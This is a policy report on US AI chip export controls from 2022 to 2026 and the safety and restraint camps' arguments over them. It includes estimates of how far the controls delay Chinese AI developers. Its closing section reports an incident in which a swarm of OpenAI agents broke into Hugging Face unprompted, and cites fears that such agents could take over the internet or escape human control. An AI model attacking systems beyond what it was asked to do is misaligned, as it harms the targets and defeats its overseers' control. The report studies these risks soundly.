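# AI Chip Controls: Safety Through Compute Governance and the Restraint Case for Loosening Them

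## Chip controls and the two camps that argue about them

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic of artificial intelligence, mainly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Chip controls are government rules on who may buy or use them. The United States has restricted sales of its most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, and in November 2026 it extended the restrictions to Chinese companies that rent these chips in other countries.

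Two camps that both oppose a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, disagree about whether chip controls slow that race or speed it up. Some researchers and campaigners fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control, and many of them want governments to restrict and track AI chips. Advocates of restraint, a school of US foreign policy that rejects American primacy and prefers coexisting with rivals to pressuring them, reply that the restrictions speed up the race between the United States and China and raise the risk of war.

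### Why governments reach for chips

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, including the H100, the H200 and the newer Blackwell line. AMD sells rival chips, and Google and Amazon design their own. All four companies outsource the manufacturing of their most advanced chips, nearly all of it to TSMC of Taiwan, which uses lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands builds and fast memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. China's leading designer is Huawei, whose Ascend chips now come from SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer that cannot buy ASML's best machines.

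This supply chain is narrow, which gives Washington influence over chips made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over chips made in foreign factories with American technology or tools. A chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia can therefore need an American licence.

A developer of AI needs data, algorithms and compute, the computing power that trains and runs a model. The first two are hard to police. Anyone with access can copy a data set in minutes, and a training method can leave a laboratory in an employee's head. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues set out the contrast with chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the fullest early statement of the case, though Tim Hwang had already treated hardware as a lever for policy in 2018. They point to four properties:

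- Compute is detectable. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 70 megawatts before anyone adds the cooling, and a site of that size is hard to hide.
- It is excludable. A supplier can refuse to ship a chip, and a chip in one buyer's rack is not in another's.
- It is quantifiable. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a regulator who knows how many chips a developer ran, and for how long, can work out an upper limit on the size of the training run.
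- Its supply chain is concentrated in the few companies just named.

Compute governance is the steering of AI development by monitoring, allocating or restricting chips and data centres. Sastry and colleagues proposed it for three purposes: to let governments see who is building what, to direct compute towards some uses and away from others, and to enforce limits. They also warned that it could threaten privacy and concentrate power in whoever does the governing. A ban on exports to one country is one application. Others include a cap on the size of training runs that also binds American laboratories, and a register of chips with no ban attached. People who argue about "compute governance" are often arguing only about the export ban, which causes much of the confusion between the camps.

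The four properties also have weaknesses. Excludability fails when a chip's owner rents out its time over the internet, because the customer can use the chip without having it. Counting also becomes less informative as algorithms improve, because a developer can reach the same capability with fewer operations. The history of the US rules is largely one of officials running into the first problem and others like it.

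### The US rules, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, sets the rules. It measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is nearly 16,000.

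According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the first rule, issued in October 2022, covered advanced computing chips, the equipment for making them, and their use in supercomputers. It controlled chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips above a set speed. Nvidia responded with the H800, which was about as fast as an H100 at AI calculations but had slower links to other chips, and sold it legally in China.

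In October 2023, BIS replaced its link-speed test with one based on performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The new test made it harder to evade the controls by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones. The same revision extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to catch shipments that passed through third parties. A chip now needed a licence at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 if its density reached 5.92, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025). Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400 and ample memory, a combination that suits inference, the running of a model after training.

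In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exclusions for 18 allies, and controlled the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, told the company in July that it would grant licences, and in August settled on a 15 per cent share of the revenue for the government.

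In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened the controls further with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had previously presumed they would refuse licences to ship such chips to China. They would now review applications case by case, subject to conditions, for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the limits are just above the AMD chip's figures. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20, which the administration had blocked nine months earlier.

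Ten months later, on 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the controls with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a Wall Street Journal story, gives as the reason that renting chips abroad, mostly in Malaysia, provided about 24 per cent of China's AI computing power. The figure is an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank that has argued for tight controls, and nobody outside the companies concerned can check it closely.

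Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the American list of states under an arms embargo. That list includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS will presume the exporter knew if the data centre is unable or unwilling to say who its customers are. The rule also covers chips already abroad. An operator who starts renting to Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence, and one who was already renting has 90 days to get a licence or face future restrictions.

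Twelve million TPP is the combined power of about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running nonstop at full speed, 750 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the abandoned Diffusion Rule's threshold for advanced models, and real training runs reach perhaps a third of full speed. The 12 million TPP threshold therefore allows university work, small models and modest services but rules out frontier training. BIS adds together the capacity of "linked" data centres, which share work as one pool, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Several small, unlinked sites would seem to remain below the threshold. They would be of little use for one huge training run but could still serve customers or run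 experiments.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products and videos for online shops and social media. To qualify, a data centre must provide the computing exclusively for recommendation. This may be awkward to apply, because Alibaba and ByteDance both rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia and, according to Mint, both develop advanced models alongside their commercial business.

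Separately, exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is an American company or its subsidiary and the exporter files reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose these five countries for a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips might end up with buyers who could not have bought them directly. Holland & Knight also count a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities, among the new measures. The 2023 revision had already covered a country group that includes the UAE, which may be why the rule's summary leaves out the UAE.

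The rule also uses the phrase "Super Intelligence" where older rules use "artificial intelligence". An executive order required the change, which has nothing to do with machines that surpass people.

The rule's legal basis is less firm than its text suggests. BIS had long advised cloud companies that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the seller ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also lobbied for a new statute on remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one. The House has passed such a bill, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026), but the rule came out without a new statute. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the rule, which WilmerHale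 takes as a sign of a split between agencies.

The rules have not tightened steadily over time. In a single year, the same administration opened a route for selling H200s to China and closed the route for renting them in Malaysia. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that on the day of the November rule, shortly before he was due to meet Xi Jinping, President Trump called selling the less advanced chips "a good thing, not a bad thing". These decisions and remarks reflect more than one idea of what the controls are for, and the origin of the oldest idea is disputed.

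### How an idea from AI safety reached export policy

Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, is a leading critic of the controls. In his 2025 Cairo Review essay, *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he traces the idea of compute as a chokepoint to circles concerned with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He begins with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report whose contributors included Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Jack Clark. He argues that the worry was at first misuse by anybody, but that around 2021 and 2022 it shifted to China, as a state that might misuse AI or reach human-level AI first. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, linked compute to national security in a speech in the autumn of 2022, and the October controls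 followed.

Triolo also describes the funding and staffing links behind the controls. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in the effective altruism movement, was a major donor to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Former CSET staff then worked on the controls in the White House and the Commerce Department.

The second account, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, comes from the opposing camp. Transformer covers AI policy, and its main funder, as the article discloses, is the same Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Citing WIRED's reporting, the article names Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Bostrom's institute. Their careers overlapped at CSET and in the White House science office. But the article gives more weight to industry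 and defence. China's national AI plan of 2017 alarmed Washington, contractors such as Palantir and Scale AI used the alarm to argue for larger military budgets, and in 2021 a national commission under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

The two accounts agree that people with a background in AI safety were involved. Neither shows that their fears about AI decided the outcome, and some of the evidence suggests otherwise. A footnote in Triolo's account cites Bostrom's judgment that a small group was more likely to win a decisive advantage through an algorithmic breakthrough than by controlling most of the world's compute, so his work is an unlikely basis for a chokepoint strategy. According to Transformer, talk of imminent human-level AI took hold among senior officials after the release of ChatGPT, which came a month after the first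 controls. Washington had also been withholding chips from China for years on ordinary military grounds. It refused Intel a licence to supply a Chinese supercomputer in 2015, and in 2020 it cut Huawei off from TSMC.

Officials explain the controls in those military terms. Sullivan said in his September 2022 speech that the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the 2022 and 2023 rules as a way to keep China from buying or making chips "critical for military advantage". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes the safety argument more clearly, although he mixes it with geopolitics. In a 2024 essay that The Cairo Review quotes at length, he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain an edge in powerful AI by "blocking or delaying adversaries' access to key resources like chips and semiconductor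 equipment". He credited the strategy to a draft from RAND, a research organisation that Open Philanthropy also funded.

AI safety circles most likely supplied expertise, vocabulary and some of the staff for a policy that the security establishment already had reasons to want. If safety concerns had produced the controls, their defenders could expect officials to run them for safety's sake. But a policy with military aims may improve safety only incidentally, or not at all.

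### The critics who want restraint

The Quincy Institute for Responsible Statecraft, a think tank founded in 2019 with money from both George Soros and Charles Koch, is the main base for advocates of restraint in Washington. Its scholars generally argue that the United States overstates foreign threats and makes enemies by trying to dominate. Jake Werner, a historian of China who directs its East Asia programme, applies this argument to technology. He distinguishes competition, in which each country tries to do better, from exclusion, in which one tries to shut the other out of markets and technologies it needs in order to develop. Chip controls are exclusion by his definition, and he expects them to strengthen the people in Beijing who already believe that America will never accept China's rise.

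Triolo reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons, as does Alvin Graylin, a technology entrepreneur who wrote a 2025 article with him in MIT Technology Review on the AI arms race. They object to controls on AI chips in particular, rather than starting from a general theory of American power. They argue that the controls set up a contest in which each government fears that the other is about to gain a permanent advantage, and in which Taiwan, where the chips are made, becomes the place to attack. Triolo adds that the controls cost Western chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars and block any worldwide agreement on AI safety, since no such agreement can work without China. The label "restraint camp" thus covers several views that share a conclusion, and some of the people it covers would not use it for themselves.

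Triolo rejects the charge that critics of the controls would do nothing. In The Cairo Review he asks for a channel between Washington and Beijing on advanced AI, with looser controls on inference chips as a possible first gesture, and for a revival of the international safety talks that Britain began at Bletchley Park in 2023. He wants Chinese companies to join the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, and the whole industry to move to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The last proposal would lose him many allies in the safety camp, because a developer cannot recall such a model or keep users from removing its safeguards. He gives no evidence for his claim that the Chinese companies at the frontier have "little or no links to China's military", and much of the official case for the controls depends on whether those links exist.

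### Neighbours that both camps get mistaken for

Many supporters of chip controls want America to win the AI race and have little interest in slowing AI down. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 to tell the new president that America "Must Win the AI War". Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to stay ahead of China, then started an investment fund based on the same thesis. Members of Congress from both parties press for tougher rules on similar grounds. These supporters want the controls to slow China, and slowing America too would defeat the purpose. Their argument is also easily used against safety laws. Transformer reports that opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned voters that it would let China take the lead.

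Others want to sell the chips. Nvidia has called the export controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology. David Sacks, who was President Trump's adviser on AI, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, and preferred that China run its AI on American chips rather than build its own chips. The trade association for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also resisted stronger controls. This group and the restraint camp oppose many of the same rules, but for very different reasons. The sellers talk about revenue, market share and dominance, the last of which Werner and his colleagues reject.

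The safety camp and the "win" camp are harder to separate because some people belong to both. Amodei is the clearest case. In 2017 he warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By 2025, as Triolo complains, he was among the strongest advocates of staying ahead. Amodei would presumably say that a lead for careful developers is itself a safety measure.

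Not everyone who worries about catastrophe agrees with him. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that nobody should build superintelligence, want chip limits that bind American laboratories as tightly as Chinese ones. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on catastrophic risk at Cambridge and a co-author of the study behind the Transformer article, calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. According to Triolo, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark want Chinese organisations included in work on AI safety. That is little evidence of their views on chips, since a government could invite Chinese researchers to a safety summit and still block H200 sales to China.

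## How chip limits slow a developer, and by how much

A developer that cannot buy enough chips usually keeps working, but it trains smaller models, tests fewer ideas and serves fewer customers, so it reaches any given level of ability later than it otherwise would. A simple formula estimates the delay from the size of the shortage, and for China the estimate is a matter of months.

### What a shortage does

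The slowdown is easiest to calculate for training. Training a model of a given size takes a certain number of operations, so a developer with a quarter of the chips must run them four times as long. On 100,000 H100s working at a third of full speed, a run of 10^26 operations takes about five weeks. On 25,000, it takes four and a half months, by which time competitors may have moved on to their next model. It is often better to shrink the run, which produces a weaker model.

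Weaker chips have the same effect, and slow links between them cause a further loss. A large run spreads one model over thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results. Slow links leave the chips idle part of the time, so the developer gets less computing from them than their TPP suggests.

Experiments use more compute than final training runs do, even at MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers that can copy much of what others discover, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by the research organisation Epoch AI. Some techniques also help more as runs get larger, so a developer with little compute gains less from them. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, adds that Chinese laboratories lose staff because of the shortage, since researchers there have less freedom to try out ideas and earn roughly an eighth of American salaries.

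Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training, the stage in which a model that has already learned from text practises on tasks, took 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 and will take 55 per cent by late 2026. Much of that practice consists of running the model over and over, so chips that suit inference, such as the H20, have become more useful for building models.

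A chip shortage most visibly limits a developer's ability to serve customers. A company that cannot run its model for many people earns less, and then has less to spend on more chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls can hurt a whole ecosystem more than they hurt any single training run. A country short of chips can still produce an impressive model, partly because a determined company can gather enough chips for one good training run, but the country may lack the capacity to use that model in millions of offices.

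### Turning a shortage into months

Effective compute is the number of operations a developer spends, multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Suppose that the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, and that a rival using the same methods has only 1/k as much. The rival then has today what the leader had d years ago, where g^d = k. Taking logarithms gives the delay:

delay in years = ln(k) / ln(g)

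A rival with a quarter of the leader's compute has k = 4. If the leader's hardware grows fivefold a year and its methods do not improve, the delay is 1.39 / 1.61 = 0.86 years, or about ten months. If better algorithms also triple the value of each operation every year, g is 15 and the delay falls to about six months. Because the delay depends on the logarithm of k, large shortages produce modest delays. For example, cutting the rival from a quarter of the leader's compute to a sixteenth only doubles the delay.

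Threefold algorithmic gains a year now look like a cautious assumption. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives about 3.5-fold, based on a comparison of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives several-fold, possibly tenfold or more. With tenfold gains, g is 50 and a fourfold shortage delays the rival by only four months. The rival would still be just as far behind in ability, because each month would contain more progress.

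The formula holds only while k stays constant, and a shortage can grow. If the leader's hardware grows fivefold a year and the rival's only threefold, with the same algorithmic gains for both, the rival falls about two more months behind each year. A rival with a sixteenth of the compute would be about 12 months behind, but at its own slower pace it would need 15 months to reach the leader's current level.

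The calculation also assumes that both developers use equally good methods, which copying can make untrue. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the first such model. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as many. At g = 15, a tenfold shortage should have put DeepSeek ten months behind. It did better because OpenAI had already shown that the method worked, and because the method was so new that anyone who tried it could make large gains. Epoch AI doubts that copying can generally close a tenfold gap. The leader can copy too, and a developer that learns of a new method on the day of its release still has to spend perhaps three months on a training run while the leader moves on.

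A lag in months also doesn't measure how many copies of a model each country can run. Two countries could have equally good models while one has the chips to run sixteen times as many copies, which matters for an economy, an army or a programme of automated research. The effect of a new rule is gradual, because it removes only the chips that a developer would have bought afterwards, and the ones it already owns keep working for years.

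### How short of chips China is

Huawei has closed part of its gap with Nvidia. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Nvidia's links between chips are more than ten times as fast as the standard connection used with Huawei's Ascend 910C. Huawei has since built its own network, which reaches a little under half of Nvidia's speed but has weaker software support. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, compares the two companies' published plans and estimates of how many chips each can make, and concludes that Huawei is falling further behind. Both findings can be true, because Huawei can improve its products every year and still lose ground if Nvidia improves faster and makes far more chips.

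Volume is the larger problem. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast script from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that wants AI development to slow down. Memory is one reason. Huawei could put Chinese-made memory into only about 16 per cent of this year's AI chips, and relied on stockpiles, smuggled parts and slower substitutes for the rest. How quickly Chinese factories will catch up is disputed.

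China has access to many more chips than it makes, because it buys and rents so many American ones. A Federal Reserve analysis of October 2025, cited by Just Security, estimated that the United States had about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14 per cent, a ratio of 5.3. The gap between companies is wider. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together, according to Epoch AI. The Institute for Progress estimates that the leading American laboratories have roughly 16 times the compute of their Chinese counterparts, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad, and that this gives them a lead of about 13 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports both figures. Together they imply a g of about 13, close to the 15 in the worked example.

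The export controls caused only part of this shortage. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that they make compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies, and cites public reports that these companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. If both figures are right, lower spending accounts for a factor of four in the shortage and the controls for a factor of 1.6. The table gives the delay in months for each ratio.

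| Shortage | k | g = 5 | g = 15 | g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dearer compute in China | 1.6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Worked example | 4 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| National shares of compute | 5.3 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Leading laboratories | 16 | 21 | 12 | 9 |

On the first row, the controls delayed China by one to four months. That is probably too low, because Chinese companies might have spent more if they could have bought the best chips freely, and the controls would then also explain part of the fourfold difference in spending. 80,000 Hours goes much further and attributes the fiftyfold difference in production largely to American controls, though this covers machines and memory as well as finished chips. But the controls do not explain China's whole lag, since its six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and no change in licensing policy would close that gap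 quickly.

Chinese developers say the chip shortage is real. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Zhipu delayed releases as its access to chips shrank. These statements are consistent with the spending figures but are weaker evidence, because companies have reasons to complain of hardship when they are seeking state support or explaining a late product.

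### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index and measures how long ago an American model reached the best Chinese model's score. Since 2023 the gap has averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14. Chinese laboratories tend to publish quickly, whereas American ones sometimes hold a model back for months, so comparing release dates understates the American lead. ChinaTalk adds two months to correct for this, which is a personal estimate.

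Government evaluators get similar results with different methods. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields, from mathematics to cyber operations, and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. Two of the benchmarks used questions that no developer could have trained on. Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag of open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Most, but not all, of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this figure only approximates China's lag.

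Other measures make the gap look almost closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July, beat the newest American models in a ranking of front-end coding. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites a difference of 2.7 per cent between the two countries' best models, from Stanford University's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3 per cent on a benchmark called LiveBench, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 on that benchmark, and Anthropic's scored 83.4.

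When the best models all score above 80 on the same test, a two-point difference can still represent half a year of work. Public tests also overstate the ability of models trained on similar material. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) found that Moonshot's K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish. On tests Moonshot did not choose, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the latest frontier models, notably at developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. The best estimate is that Chinese models generally lag by six to eight months, give or take a few months, though the lag may be shorter in coding, where they are strongest.

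This lag is about half of what the formula gives for a sixteenfold shortage. The Institute for Progress attributes the difference to Chinese developers copying American models. That is plausible, but the lag alone cannot confirm it, because the national ratio of 5.3 gives a delay of seven months at g = 15 with no copying. The sixteenfold ratio is probably better for comparing laboratories, since much of China's compute goes to ordinary business. But many combinations of k, g and the value of copying would fit a single observed lag, and there is little independent evidence on copying.

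### What gets through

80,000 Hours estimates that American chips will still supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027. China buys some of these chips legally. After Washington allowed sales of the H200, Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off buying it, to protect Chinese chipmakers. But Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards this year, which are made for games and design work and fall just below the export limits.

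Smuggling is the hardest channel to measure, because the people who know its size have reason to hide it. One network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips after replacing their Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand. Enforcement can reduce smuggling. After the US government threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. Some of that trade may have moved to routes that these statistics don't cover.

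Renting chips abroad has been the largest channel, accounting for about 24 per cent of China's AI compute by the Institute for Progress's estimate. Tencent has a contract with the American company Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data to the rented servers over the internet could have taken months. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already forbade such rentals, although its earlier advice had suggested they were allowed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

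If the November rule worked perfectly and China lost all of this rented compute, its shortage would grow by a factor of 1.3, and the formula gives an extra delay of five weeks at g = 15, or two months at g = 5. But the loss would be uneven. A laboratory that trains its best model in Malaysia could lose far more than a quarter of its compute, at least until it found chips in China.

Unlike the other channels, stockpiles run out. Since December 2024, the United States has banned sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Huawei has been using up what it bought before then. The full effect of a ban is therefore delayed, and anyone who judges it in its first year will underrate it.

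The remaining channel, distillation, needs no chips to cross a border. A developer puts many questions to a stronger model, records the answers and trains its own model on them. It gains skills that the stronger model's owner developed through long and expensive trial and error. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports Anthropic's finding that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. In a separate experiment, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after it was trained on 800,000 examples from a larger model.

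The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation recovers about six and a half months of the 13-month delay that China's chip shortage should cause. In the formula, this is equivalent to quadrupling the Chinese laboratories' compute. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly thinks that the gap could almost double without distillation. Both estimates rest on a few experiments. Epoch AI looked at some of the same evidence and found enormous compute savings on one mathematics test, much smaller ones on a test of scientific knowledge, and perhaps several-fold savings across a broad range of skills. It also found that smaller student models benefit less. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 72.6 per cent on a mathematics competition, while a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 28.9 per cent.

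Others think the companies that complain of distillation overstate it. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes most of it as routine, such as using a good model to clean and sort existing data, and calls the effect of the campaigns that Anthropic exposed very mixed. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from universities into ordinary industry, but that it cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities.

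American companies are now trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says that its new measures, such as hiding a model's reasoning, have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects them to find workarounds. ChinaTalk explains that hiding reasoning protects a model's mathematical skills better than its programming skills, because a customer who uses a model to write software has to see the code and the steps it took. If the measures hold, the next year will provide the best test so far of the institute's estimate. The Chinese lag should grow by several months, and if it barely changes, distillation helped Chinese developers less than its critics claim.

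### A slower rival and an unchanged frontier

The delays calculated so far all apply to the developer that is behind. Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's index has come from the United States, and no American laboratory needs an export licence to buy chips at home. If an American laboratory is going to build the first AI system able to escape human control, denying chips to Chinese developers will not postpone it. For people who fear catastrophe from whichever system is most advanced, this is the main limit of export controls as a safety measure.

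The controls can delay Chinese developers in matching a dangerous ability that an American model already has. 80,000 Hours expects China to match Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that first raised serious national security concerns, within months. If a Chinese company then publishes its model's parameters, anyone can use it for hacking. Each month of delay gives the owners of hospitals, banks and power grids another month to repair the flaws that such a model would find. The delay helps only if they know what is coming and use the time.

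Slowing the frontier would require limits on the leading developers, and limiting their compute growth would slow them more than a one-time loss of chips. In the model used in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, progress in the length of task that AI can complete slows in proportion to compute growth, because better algorithms also depend on experiments that use chips. If compute grew half as fast, an ability now two years away would be four years away. Taking away three-quarters of a developer's chips once, then letting its compute grow at the old rate, would delay it by four to ten months. Export controls both reduce China's chip supply and slow its compute growth to some extent, but they do neither to the leading companies.

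The controls may even speed up American developers. Amazon says it will not have enough computing power to meet customer demand this year or next, and 80,000 Hours concludes that chips that don't go to China go to other buyers, usually American ones. The effect can be roughly estimated. If the controls make compute 60 per cent more expensive in China, China's spending would buy about 22 per cent of the world's supply without them, rather than the 14 per cent it has now. If total supply is fixed and the whole difference goes to the United States, the controls give American developers about 13 per cent more compute, which brings their next model forward by two to four weeks.

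That effect is small compared with the delay imposed on China, but it works against anyone who wants to slow the frontier. The estimate may also be too high, because some of the diverted chips go to companies that do not train advanced models, and because a laboratory short of electricity or buildings gains little from more chips. The effect should fade further over several years, since manufacturers build factories in response to demand, and China would have paid for some of that expansion if it could buy freely. The November rule may have the same effect on chips already installed in Malaysia, because their owners now have to find other tenants and American developers are the most likely customers.

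## What a lead is for: time to slow down, or more reason to race

Export controls do not slow the leading American laboratories, but they might give those laboratories room to slow down by choice. Many people in the safety camp support the controls for that reason. Their argument has three premises:

1. A developer whose rival is close behind cannot afford caution, because time spent on safety may hand first place to someone less careful.
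2. Chip controls widen the gap between American and Chinese developers.
3. American developers will spend part of the wider gap on safety.

Controls seem to widen the gap, though probably by months rather than years. The other two premises are about how people behave in a race. There is less evidence on them, and it supports the argument less well.

### A year's pause on an eight-month lead

Suppose the leader is eight months ahead, near the top of the best estimates of the American lead over China, and stops improving its models for twelve months to work on safety. A rival at full speed makes twelve months of progress in that time and ends up four months ahead. If chip controls hold the rival to half speed, it makes six months of progress and is still two months behind when the leader starts again.

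After a pause, the remaining lead is L − vT, where L is the initial lead in months, T is the length of the pause in months, and v is the rival's speed as a fraction of its normal speed. A leader with an eight-month lead can pause for eight months before losing it to a rival at full speed, or sixteen months if the rival is at half speed. The leader can also slow down instead of stopping. If it works at two-thirds speed while its rival works at full speed, it loses four months of lead a year, so an eight-month lead lasts two years.

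Halving a rival's pace with export controls would be hard, because a shortage of constant size delays the rival without reducing its rate of progress. The controls would have to halve the growth of the rival's computing power for as long as the pause lasted.

Chinese laboratories may not keep advancing at full speed, however, if the leader releases nothing new for them to copy. They would probably slow down as they caught up and had to make advances on their own.

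### What Amodei wants the time for

In the best-known version of the argument, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told ChinaTalk it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. He concluded that America has to be ahead, partly because he distrusts what authoritarian governments would do with powerful AI and partly because a close contest makes everyone race.

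In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for the industry to slow down now. First, AI has begun to help build its successors, which speeds up its development. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to attack it. He fears that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

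Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for alignment.

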